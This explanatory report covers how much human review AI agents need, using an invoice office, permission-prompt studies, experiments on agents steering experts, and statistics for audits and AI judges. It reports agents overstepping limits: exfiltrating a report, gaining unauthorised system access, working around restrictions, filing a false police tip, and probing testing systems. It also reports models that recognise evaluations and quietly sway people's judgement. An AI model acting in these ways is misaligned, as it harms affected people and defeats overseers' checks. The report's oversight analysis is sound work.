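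Users responded differently to Claude's plans, rejecting 39% of them. A plan comes at a natural pause and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows well, whereas a command comes in the middle of something else and often takes technical knowledge to judge. In a separate analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

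This is a good reason to ask people about plans, but a rejection doesn't always mean the user spotted a danger. They may reject a plan because it is clumsy or because they have just thought of something better. Some harm also never appears in a plan. Inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

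The invoice office should therefore show the manager the ten plans, have software check all 1,000 actions, and require the manager's approval only for the few actions that could do serious harm. Anthropic similarly recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their business runs on. That only makes sense if such changes are rare enough for people to read each one.

### What a weak review is worth

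The payment example from the off-switch game shows how much of the benefit of review survives. Paying early is worth +10 if the goods are fine and −40 if they aren't. Suppose the reviewer approves 97% of good payments, as Claude Code's users approve prompts, and stops 13.6% of bad ones, as the testers did. If a payment has a 0.9 chance of being good, asking this reviewer is worth

0.9 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.864 × 40 = 5.27.

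The table compares that with other reviewers. All except the perfect one refuse 3% of good payments, though for the classifier that rate is only an assumption.

| Who reviews | 0.9 chance that all is well | 0.99 chance that all is well |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| A person who stops 13.6% of bad payments | 5.27 | 9.26 |
| The same person after 50 prompts, stopping 5% | 4.93 | 9.22 |
| A classifier that stops 89% | 8.29 | 9.56 |
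| A perfect reviewer | 9.0 | 9.9 |

A perfect reviewer would add 4.0 to the value of each risky payment. The person in the second row adds 0.27, about 7% of that, and does slightly more harm than good after 50 prompts. When a payment has a 0.99 chance of being good, even the fresh reviewer loses money, because refusing 3% of good payments costs more than catching a seventh of the rare bad ones saves.

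With these numbers, review is worthwhile only if more than about 5% of the payments under review are bad. Reviewing all 1,000 of the office's actions would not be worthwhile, because only 1% are harmful. Reviewing the 50 actions selected by the risk score would be, because eight of them (16%) are harmful, and each review would gain about 0.62 before counting the manager's time. So a weak reviewer can still be worth having if something else selects which actions they review.

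### When no answer is correct

A payment to a fraudster is a mistake that somebody can identify afterwards, but many of the questions the manager should decide have no correct answer, such as whether the company should pay small suppliers early and leave itself with less cash. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the agent does the work while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

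In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* They asked 50 professionals in causal inference (working out from data what caused what) to evaluate a programme that advised farms in a fictional cooperative. Each analyst worked with Claude Code for about an hour, then recommended whether to extend the programme to all farms or end it. Turner lists the five decisions the analysts faced, each with two defensible options, in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026).

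| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Levels of productivity, adjusted for other differences | Changes in productivity over time |
| Farms covered | All members | Only those enrolled |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more |
| Recommendation | Extend | End |

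For each decision by each analyst, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, not to alter the data, and to change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Assigning the agent to favor an option made analysts 72 percentage points more likely to choose it. Already having an opinion gave analysts limited protection. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), analysts who had taken a side changed it 60% of the time if the agent then disagreed, 53 points more often than when it agreed. On 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst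 had taken a side.

The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. The agent's leaning moved it by 17 points, and with only 50 people the result wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069). But predictions based on the four earlier coin flips were right for 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues ran this second analysis as an exploration, so it needs repeating. The result is plausible, though, because someone who has accepted the agent's measure, comparison, farms and weights has little left to decide.

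Little of this showed in the analysts' own accounts. Asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may have been sincere. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave listings with altered prices to estate agents and students. The altered prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it. A manager's signed explanation in the invoice office is therefore weak evidence of independent judgement.

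Most research on overreliance counts how often people accept a wrong recommendation. Here no option was wrong, so there would have been nothing to count, and a reviewer looking for errors would have approved every report. But the choice of option still matters. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents assigned opposite beliefs often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. If a manager asks agents whether paying small suppliers early is worthwhile, the answer may depend on whether they count only discounts or include avoided disputes. Deciding which to count means deciding what the company wants, which is the manager's job at the top of the hierarchy.

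Agents also have preferences that nobody gave them. Without the coin flips, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If many companies use the same model, they may all settle such questions the same way, and each will take the others' agreement as confirmation.

The trial probably overstates the effect on an accounts manager. The agent was instructed to argue for one side, and the analysts knew statistics but not farming, whereas the manager knows the suppliers. Almost a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience in analysis, but IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither experience nor education reliably reduced the effect.

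The same article gives the best argument for still keeping the agent. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. An office that removed the agents to protect the manager's independence might get more mistakes. It does better to keep the agents' work and change when the manager hears their opinion.

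### Watching people check an agent's work

The obvious way to help a reviewer who misses things is to make the display clearer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested several displays in three studies with 12 people each. All three studies used an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots as it works.

In the first study, people used the ordinary display to supervise three tasks: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes from a website, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 at the aquarium question. In one pizza order, a participant added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

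The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished work. People caught the most errors with a list that compared the task's requirements with what the agent had done. They caught the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps, which was also the summary they liked least. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process, which is what a flowchart shows best.

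In the third study, the researchers tested a new display built around the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to be meaningful in such a small group. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. A company that judged the display by speed and reviewers' opinions of it would have considered it a success.

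Experienced users have their own ways of saving time. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of whom used coding agents every day. The developers watched agents and reviewed the results, but they also set limits and planned the work with the agent before it began. This fits the finding that users push back on plans. They found it harder to review the finished code, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

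The shortcut is sensible if the tests cover what matters. The equivalent in the invoice office is to approve anything marked "matches purchase order", which fails when a fraudster quotes a real order number. Dhanorkar and colleagues deliberately chose heavy users in well-resourced organisations, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The researchers expect less experienced people to find oversight harder.

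### Losing the skill to review

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems get worse with time, because using agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. They start from an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator must take over when the machine fails, which tends to be when the work is hardest. People who rely on agents have fewer occasions to look for evidence or weigh alternatives, and those who learn a job with agents already in place may never become expert at it. For example, a deputy who joined the office after it adopted agents may never have matched an invoice by hand.

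Expertise doesn't reliably keep people from relying too much on AI either. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts do this too, especially just outside their own field. Even within their field, automated aids may harm the performance of the most skilled experts most. In a study of 50 professional mammogram readers, described in The Transmitter, the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid.

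The permission trial seems to support the opposite policy. If a classifier stops 89% of dangerous commands and isn't affected by fatigue, the safest course may be to let it review commands instead of prompting people. Mitchell and colleagues could object that people would then get even less practice, but someone who approves prompt after prompt without reading them isn't practising much and would lose little skill without the prompts. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence of lasting damage is also still limited for AI agents, since much of it comes from older kinds of automation or early studies of chatbots.

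Once a classifier handles routine review, people are there to catch the cases it misses, and the testers stopped only 5% of those. Automated review therefore raises the standard human reviewers have to meet, while removing the daily work that might have helped them meet it.

The office can act on both arguments by automating routine review and deliberately maintaining the manager's skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and building in points where the system makes them stop and think. The manager and the deputy could also each process a dozen invoices a week without the agents. That would take an hour or two, and the office would still have two people who could do the job if the agents had to stop.

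### How to test the manager's review

The invoice office can measure its own manager with four methods, all of which fit into ordinary work.

1. **Seed errors.** A seeded error is a known bad item placed among real ones to measure the catch rate. An auditor writes bad payments modelled on harm that the office has actually suffered, such as a changed account number or a duplicate with a new invoice number. An engineer makes sure that an approved seed never reaches the bank. The manager should know that seeds exist, but not when they will come. Two a day gives about 40 a month, and if the manager stops 20 of them, the catch rate is 50%, give or take about 15 percentage points.

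The AI reviewers should judge the same seeds as the manager, so that the office can fill in the same four boxes as in the permission trial. If the manager stops only what the AI reviewers already stop, the manager's approval adds nothing on those cases. Some seeds should be hard to spot, because a manager who catches every crude one may still miss a good one. Seeds can also make the manager look better than they are, because people look harder for harm when they expect it. A random daily pile of 50 actions contains one harmful action every two days, so adding two seeds a day makes harmful actions five times as common.

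2. **Record the manager's view before showing the AI's.** For perhaps five of the day's actions, the screen hides the AI's verdict until the manager has decided and typed a one-line reason. The manager then sees the verdict and may change the decision. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) used this design and found that accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after people read the AI's analysis. The office should count both kinds of change, because an average improvement can hide cases in which the AI talked the manager out of a correct answer. An auditor who knows the facts has to say which answers were correct, and should write them down before looking at the manager's.

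3. **Randomise the AI's recommendation where that is safe.** This is the only one of the four that measures influence on questions without a correct answer. For a small discount, the AI might recommend either taking it or keeping the cash until the due date, and a coin flip decides which. Suppose the manager takes the discount 80% of the time when the AI recommends it and 30% of the time when it recommends waiting. The recommendation then moves the decision by 50 points, compared with 72 for the analysts. The manager should agree to the test in advance, both options must be acceptable, and the AI's arguments must be honest. Nobody should randomise a warning about fraud. A company that dislikes the idea can randomise whether the manager sees a recommendation at all.

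4. **Track the catch rate by workload.** The office records how many actions the manager had already reviewed that day when each seed came up, and places the seeds at random positions in the queue. That avoids the weakness in the permission trial, because the same person faces seeds both early and late. If the manager stops 12 of 20 seeds in the first half of the queue and 6 of 20 in the second half, fatigue is the likely reason, though chance could still produce a gap that size. If the same pattern continues for three months, chance is a poor explanation.

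The auditor should keep seeds and randomised cases out of the supplier records and out of any data that trains the agents or the risk score. Otherwise the agents may learn from payments that never existed.

The right fix depends on how the review fails. If the manager catches planted errors early in the queue but not late, the queue is too long. If the manager misses them from the first review of the morning, a shorter queue won't help much, and the office should check whether the screen shows the facts needed to spot the error. If the manager's first answers are sound but the final ones follow the AI's mistakes, the office should hide the AI's verdict until the manager has decided. If the manager's answers follow the coin flip on questions about what the company wants, the agents should present the best case for each option and ask for the manager's priorities before they start the analysis.

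## Measuring how much human review can be cut, and when to restore it

An office can find out directly how much of its manager's review it needs by doing comparable work with more and with less review, then having independent people judge the outcomes. Knowing the manager's catch rate may not be enough to determine this.

### Comparing more review with less

In the invoice office, the risk score selects 50 actions a day for the manager, and eight of them (16%) are harmful. An engineer could flip a coin for each of the 50 to decide whether the manager reviews it or it goes ahead without review. Auditors would later collect the full facts about every action and judge whether the final outcome was harmful, without knowing whether the manager had reviewed it. They would also record the good payments the manager refused, the delays and the manager's hours.

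The coin flip avoids the weakness in Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode in real use, which was that users had chosen the mode themselves.

The length of the test depends on what share of harmful actions the manager stops. If the manager stops half, 8% of actions in the reviewed group will end in harm, compared with 16% in the other group. With 255 actions in each group, the test has an 80% chance of detecting that difference and takes about ten working days. If the manager stops only 13.6% of harmful actions, the groups differ by 2.2 percentage points, and the office needs about 4,200 actions in each group, or eight months of work, for the same chance of detecting the difference.

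If harm is near zero in both groups, the agents don't need this review, but if it is 16% in both, the review isn't working and the office should repair it before considering removing it. A test that is too small will also show no clear difference, so the office should decide beforehand how large an increase in harm it would accept. It should cut the review only if the confidence interval for the increase lies entirely below that figure.

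The test also lets some harm through. About 41 of the 255 unreviewed actions would be harmful, twice as many as with review, so the office should run the test only on actions it can reverse. For irreversible actions, the manager can review everything as usual while an analyst works out what would have happened if some had skipped review. This replay is safe, but it can't show how skipping review would change behaviour. A manager with a shorter queue may catch more, and agents may take less care if they can tell that their actions won't be reviewed.

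### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Human audits are the expensive part of any such test. To detect a rise in harm from 1% to 1.5% across all the office's actions, auditors would have to judge about 7,700 actions in each group. An AI reviewer can cheaply label all 20,000 actions in a month, but some of its labels will be wrong.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small random sample of human labels to correct the AI's average. If a label is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, then

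estimated harm rate = average AI label for all actions + average of (human label − AI label) in the human sample.

For example, the AI flags 1,180 of the 20,000 actions, or 5.9%. People label 400 actions picked at random and find four harmful ones, while the AI flags 23 of the same 400. The AI therefore overstates harm by 19 actions in 400, or 4.75 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 5.9 − 4.75 = 1.15%. An inaccurate AI makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the human sample is random.

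Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses a closely related method to work out how many human labels a study needs. Suppose people label n items, an AI labels N items, and r is the correlation between their labels. Rearranging Kim's formula, the human labels are worth

1 / (r²/N + (1 − r²)/n)

human labels without any help from AI. When AI labels are abundant, this is close to n/(1 − r²). The table shows what 200 human labels are worth.

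| Correlation r | Unlimited AI labels | 20,000 AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 267 | 266 |
| 0.8 | 556 | 546 |
| 0.95 | About 2,050 | About 1,880 |

A better AI therefore helps much more than extra labels from a mediocre one. In one of Kim's examples, a study needs to be as precise as it would be with 100 human labels. Doubling the AI labels from 200 to 400 cuts the number of human labels it needs from 33 to 25 if r² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if r² is 0.1.

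People should also label more of the items the AI predicts badly. In another example, the AI labels 500 items of a kind it predicts well (r² = 0.8) and 500 of a kind it predicts badly (r² = 0.3). In the best design, people label 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, 94 in all. Labeling 150 of the first kind and 45 of the second gives the same precision but takes 195 labels. The gain over sampling both kinds at the same rate is smaller, at most about 13% in the cases Kim tried.

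The value of r has to come from a pilot study, and a pilot that overestimates r leads to too few human labels. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. The method also treats human labels as correct, so it can't fix careless auditors' mistakes.

### Why AI labels save little when harm is rare

An AI reviewer can agree with people on nearly every action and still have a low correlation (r) with them. The reviewer that catches 80% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest agrees with a perfect auditor about 95% of the time. But its correlation with the auditor is 0.32, mainly because only eight of the 58 or so actions it flags each day are harmful. With its help, 200 human labels are as informative as 223 without it.

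Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, its labels can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

In the invoice office, for example, the agents act harmlessly 990 times in 1,000. A reviewer with the same 99% accuracy makes ten mistakes in 1,000 judgements. At best, it catches all ten harmful actions and wrongly flags ten harmless ones, so half its flags are wrong. That makes r² 0.495, so each human label is worth 1.98 labels.

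The limit applies whenever the reviewer misjudges actions at least as often as the agents get them wrong. This is likely when a cheap model reviews expensive agents, when the reviewer is a copy of the agents' model, or when the agents run on a new model that is better than any available judge. As the agents become more reliable, a reviewer must be more accurate to avoid the limit.

A reviewer can avoid it when harm is common or when the reviewer's job is easier than the agents'. Among the 50 risky actions, 16% of which are harmful, a reviewer that is right 95% of the time could make each human label worth up to 3.5 labels. Software that compares an account number with the one in the contract has an easier job than the agent that chose the account, so it may make fewer mistakes.

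### Correcting for a judge's known error rates

Another correction starts from the AI's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that medical researchers have used since the 1970s for imperfect screening tests. In the office's terms,

true harm rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

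If the AI flags 5.75% of actions, catches 80% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, the true rate of harmful actions is (5.75 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 1%. Without this correction, the raw score can be too high or too low. In one example, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less than 75% of the time, and understates the accuracy of better models.

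This formula can use older labels. If the share of harmful actions changes from month to month but the AI's error rates stay the same, the formula still gives an unbiased estimate with last month's error rates. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can become biased then, so it would need a fresh random sample. However, a new kind of fraud could change the error rates too.

When harm is rare, small mistakes in the error rates change the estimated harm rate a lot. If the false-alarm rate in the example is really 4%, the true harm rate is 2.3%, more than double the first estimate.

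*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a test of whether a failure rate is below a limit. Suppose the office wants to show that fewer than 2% of its actions are harmful. If exactly 2% were harmful, the AI would flag 6.5% of actions, so the flagged share has to be below 6.5% by a margin that covers the uncertainty. If people have labelled 1,000 random actions and found ten harmful ones, the margin is about 1.2 points, and the flagged share must be below 5.3%. The AI flags 5.75%, so the office fails the test.

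Yet the same 1,000 human labels would have been enough to pass the test on their own, because ten harmful actions in 1,000 put the rate below 1.7% with 95% confidence. Feng and colleagues prove that AI labels improve the test only if the judge is good enough, and this judge isn't good enough when harm is rare. Their method does help the company choose a replacement by showing where the current judge is weak.

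### What a clean record can prove

If auditors find no failures in n random audits, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. This is because the chance of n clean audits at a failure rate of p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n. It therefore takes about 3,000 clean audits to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%. Each failure the auditors find raises the bound.

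| Failures found | Upper bound | With 3,000 audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.16% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.21% |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 0.26% |

These bounds assume that auditors recognise every failure they see. If they catch only a share c of failures, the bound for a clean record of n audits becomes 3/(c × n). The testers in Anthropic's permission trial caught only 13.6%. At that rate, 3,000 clean audits would support a bound of only 0.74%, and supporting 0.1% would take about 22,000. At 50 audits a day, 3,000 audits take three months and 22,000 take nearly two years. Improving the auditors is usually cheaper than adding audits, and seeded errors show whether they have improved.

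Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high, because at 1,000 actions a day it means one bad action every day. If the bad action is a large payment to a fraudster, the manager might accept one a year at most, and no audit sample could demonstrate a rate that low. For such actions, the office has to rely on safeguards that don't depend on a measured rate, such as phoning the supplier and having the software block payments above a limit.

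The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If 3,000 payments all follow from ten plans, one bad plan could spoil hundreds of them, and even if all ten are good, that is little evidence that the next plan will be. The auditor should then sample a few payments from each of many plans.

### Qualifying a system with its reviewer

The office cares about the errors left after agents and people have done their work. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a paper from the data company Scale AI, test the two together. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and said how confident it was. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician, and the rest would stand. Therefore

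reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy after review.

The researchers used half of the cases to choose each system's threshold, aiming five points above the target to allow for luck. They then applied the threshold unchanged to the other 375 cases. A system qualified only if its lower 95% confidence bound reached the target. This table gives the results for a target of 76%, assuming clinicians get 90% of the reviewed cases right.

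| System | Accuracy alone | Sent to a human | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only by sending everything |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes. GLM-5.2 seemed to need the least review, and its estimated reliability met the target, but the evidence didn't rule out a true reliability below 76%. An office that cuts review as soon as its average looks good enough will often cut too far. Across all the targets Chatrath and colleagues tried, only 46% of thresholds chosen without the five-point allowance qualified, compared with 95%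 of those chosen with it.

The results depend heavily on how accurate human reviewers are assumed to be. No clinician reviewed any of these answers. When the researchers repeated the analysis with other assumed accuracies, the share of cases sent to a human changed sharply.

| | Reviewer right 80% of the time | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, target 76% | 41.6% | 29.6% | 25.6% |
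| GPT-5.4, target 76% | 68.8% | 39.2% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, target 76% | 100% | 49.1% | 36.3% |
| Average of all systems and targets | 76.3% | 53.0% | 38.9% |

The method sends reviewers more cases when they are weaker, which is reasonable only if their accuracy doesn't fall as the queue grows. The analysis assumes it doesn't, but tired reviewers probably become less accurate.

Chatrath and colleagues also calculate the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still qualify with its chosen threshold, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5. Their published figures imply that about 55% of the answers Sonnet 5 sent for review were already right. If a reviewer approved 97% of those and corrected 13.6% of the wrong ones, about 59% would end up right, and Sonnet 5 would no longer qualify. A company can use the same calculation to set the accuracy its reviewers need, then test them with seeded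 errors.

A system can also reach the right verdict through faulty work. About 22% of the runs had a serious fault in how the system reached its verdict. When the researchers counted those runs as failures even if the verdict was right, the average share of cases sent to a human rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. The invoice office should likewise count a payment to a new account as a failure if nobody phoned to check the account, even if it turned out to be genuine.

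### Why a passed test may not carry over

A test covers the models, tools and suppliers that the office had at the time. Under Chatrath and colleagues' rules, a company that changes only its target or its estimate of the reviewers can recalculate from the old runs. If it changes the agents, their tools or the kind of cases, it must rerun the test.

AI models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of how the model would behave at work, though it doesn't prove the model would have acted worse if it hadn't suspected a test.

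Earlier models have this problem too. Willison quotes Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on tests with extreme scenarios such as framing someone for financial crimes. The model often said it recognised the test, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real situation. An earlier AISI report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, uses 25 expert interviews to examine how audits and monitoring could get weaker as AI improves.

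Monitors that look for bad behaviour miss some of it too. AISI checked one of its monitors against cheating attempts that people had found by hand, and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. In one case, a mistake in the set-up had made a task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. Nobody had designed a test for this behaviour, and a security alert revealed it.

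Random audits of finished work avoid part of the problem, because an agent making a payment can't know whether an auditor will pick it at random a week later. The agent may still behave differently if it can tell real work from tests, but the audit then measures its behaviour on real work, which is what matters. The office should therefore use staged tests to find failures and audits of real work to decide how much review to cut.

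### Cutting review in steps

Some decisions stay with the manager whatever the measurements show. For the rest, the office should cut review for one kind of decision at a time. Small price differences are a good place to start, because the office can usually recover an overpayment. Suppose 20 of them a day now wait for the manager, the office will accept harm in at most 1%, and its auditor catches 80% of bad payments, as measured with seeded errors. The office then needs 3/(0.8 × 0.01) = 375 clean audits before each further cut.

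| Step | Manager reviews before payment | Auditor checks afterwards | Condition for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All 20 a day | None | The agents pass a test on past decisions |
| 1 | 10 a day, picked at random | The other 10 | 375 clean audits (about 38 working days) |
| 2 | None | 10 a day, picked at random | Another 375 clean audits |
| 3 | None | 2 a day, picked at random | None; these audits continue |

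The first step saves no human time, but it shows what happens when payments go out without review. The number of human checks then falls from 20 a day to 10, and then to 2.

If the auditor finds a harmful payment, the office should fix the cause, then start a new sample whose size it sets in advance. It can't extend the old sample until the average looks better, because that would give it more chances to pass by luck. A sample that allows for one failure needs about 590 audits.

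Two audits a day are enough to detect a large rise in harm within a month, but not a small one. If harm rises to 10%, a month's 40 audits have a 96% chance of revealing at least one case. If it rises to 2%, the chance is slightly under half. An office that needs to notice small changes quickly should stay at step 2.

The office should write down what reverses a cut before it makes one.

1. **Serious harm that nobody can undo.** One case is enough. The manager goes back to reviewing everything of that kind, and the office checks what else the same agents handle.
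2. **An agent that works around a restriction or misreports what it did.** This also sends the office back to step 0, even if no money is lost, because the audits assume that agents leave an honest record.
3. **Too many failures in the audits.** Two harmful payments in a month's 40 audits send the office back one step. If the true rate were still 1%, that would happen by chance in about 4% of months.
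4. **A change in the system or the work.** A new model, tool or group of suppliers sends the office back to step 1 until the agents pass again.
5. **Weaker checking.** If the auditor starts to miss seeded errors, the earlier clean audits no longer support the same bound. If nobody has audited anything for two weeks, the permission to skip review should expire automatically.

Restoring review should be easier than cutting it. Either the manager or the auditor should be able to restore it alone and immediately, before the investigation, but both should have to agree to a cut. The manager also needs time to do the restored reviews. Twenty reviews a day at ten minutes each take more than three hours, so an office that has filled those hours with other work can't in practice restore them.

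### When Anthropic took access away

Anthropic had to make such a reversal in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of the company's most powerful models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 items in its investigation, which suggests how much work it can take to search for rare failures afterwards.

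In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that, during tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

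In one of those actions, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (both 2026), the site marked the tip as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

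Under the office's rule, working around a restriction is enough to reverse a cut in human review, even when the damage is small. The false tip did little harm because the site marked it as spam, but another site might not have had a filter. Anthropic's response also fits the rule because it removed the access for all internal evaluations, not only for the model that had misused it. That makes sense when nobody yet knows how many models would do the same.

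The delay is the weakest part of the case. In two months, the invoice agents would take about 40,000 actions, around 400 of them harmful. A rule for restoring review protects the office only once somebody notices the signal, so the office should also limit how long noticing may take. Daily audits, a phone number for suppliers and automatic alerts all shorten the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such alert. When a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access, a classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and notifies a person.

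### Legal limits

Many AI developers and governments now favour "graduated autonomy", in which approval rules are loosened as agents prove reliable. The steps above are one version of it. In its governance framework for AI agents, Singapore asks organisations to define checkpoints that need human approval, and lists four reasons for having them: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. The first two reasons still apply when an agent has good audit results.

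Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, effective oversight of a high-risk system includes being able to override its output and stop it. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, so a company could meet it while cutting routine review. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents*, the EU has delayed the obligations for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

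Many agents will fall outside those obligations, because a system is high-risk under the Act only if it is part of certain regulated products or has a use on a specific list, such as education or the administration of justice. An ordinary invoice system probably isn't high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act's oversight rules suit agents badly, since companies build agents to work largely without people. It may therefore be a long time before the law specifies how much review a company must keep.

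### Whether competition will let review last

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed in his 2023 talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that AI systems should ask for human approval before any consequential action. The person would have to understand the reasons, costs and benefits rather than just click "okay", and the AI might even quiz them to check. Schulman expected strong pressure to drop the requirement because it would slow things down. He also saw a risk that regulators would use it to keep AI out of work it should be doing.

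The journalist Timothy B. Lee is more optimistic. In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI, he responds to a warning by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others that companies may have to cut back on human checks or lose to competitors that do. Lee says banks and hospitals already accept slow reviews because a serious mistake would hurt them more than speed would help. Large decisions are usually proposed and reviewed before they are carried out, and carrying them out often takes far longer than the review. If a factory takes two years to build, a month spent checking an AI's blueprint hardly matters. For routine work, Lee would limit what agents can access and release their changes gradually.

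Both are right, but about different decisions. Lee describes getting tired of Claude Code's requests and giving it blanket permission for many common commands, which is what Schulman predicted. Companies that want speed will probably drop frequent, small approvals, and they may not lose much, since people catch so little when they give them. Reviewing a few large decisions takes much less time and is easier to defend.

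Lee's case is weaker where it relies on containing the agents. One commenter objected that a sandbox, a closed environment for running an agent, works only if the agent can't break out, and that human approval works only if the agent can't talk people into giving it. Anthropic's tests in 2026 showed a simpler weakness, because someone had left an environment connected to the internet and agents didn't have to break out of it.

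The invoice office is under less competitive pressure to cut reviews than a software company, because most of its payments can wait a day. A competitor that removes all its reviews saves perhaps one salary, and one $20,000 transfer to a fraudster would cancel much of that saving. Pressure from inside the office will probably be harder to resist, especially after a year of clean audits, when the two remaining daily checks look like a waste of time.
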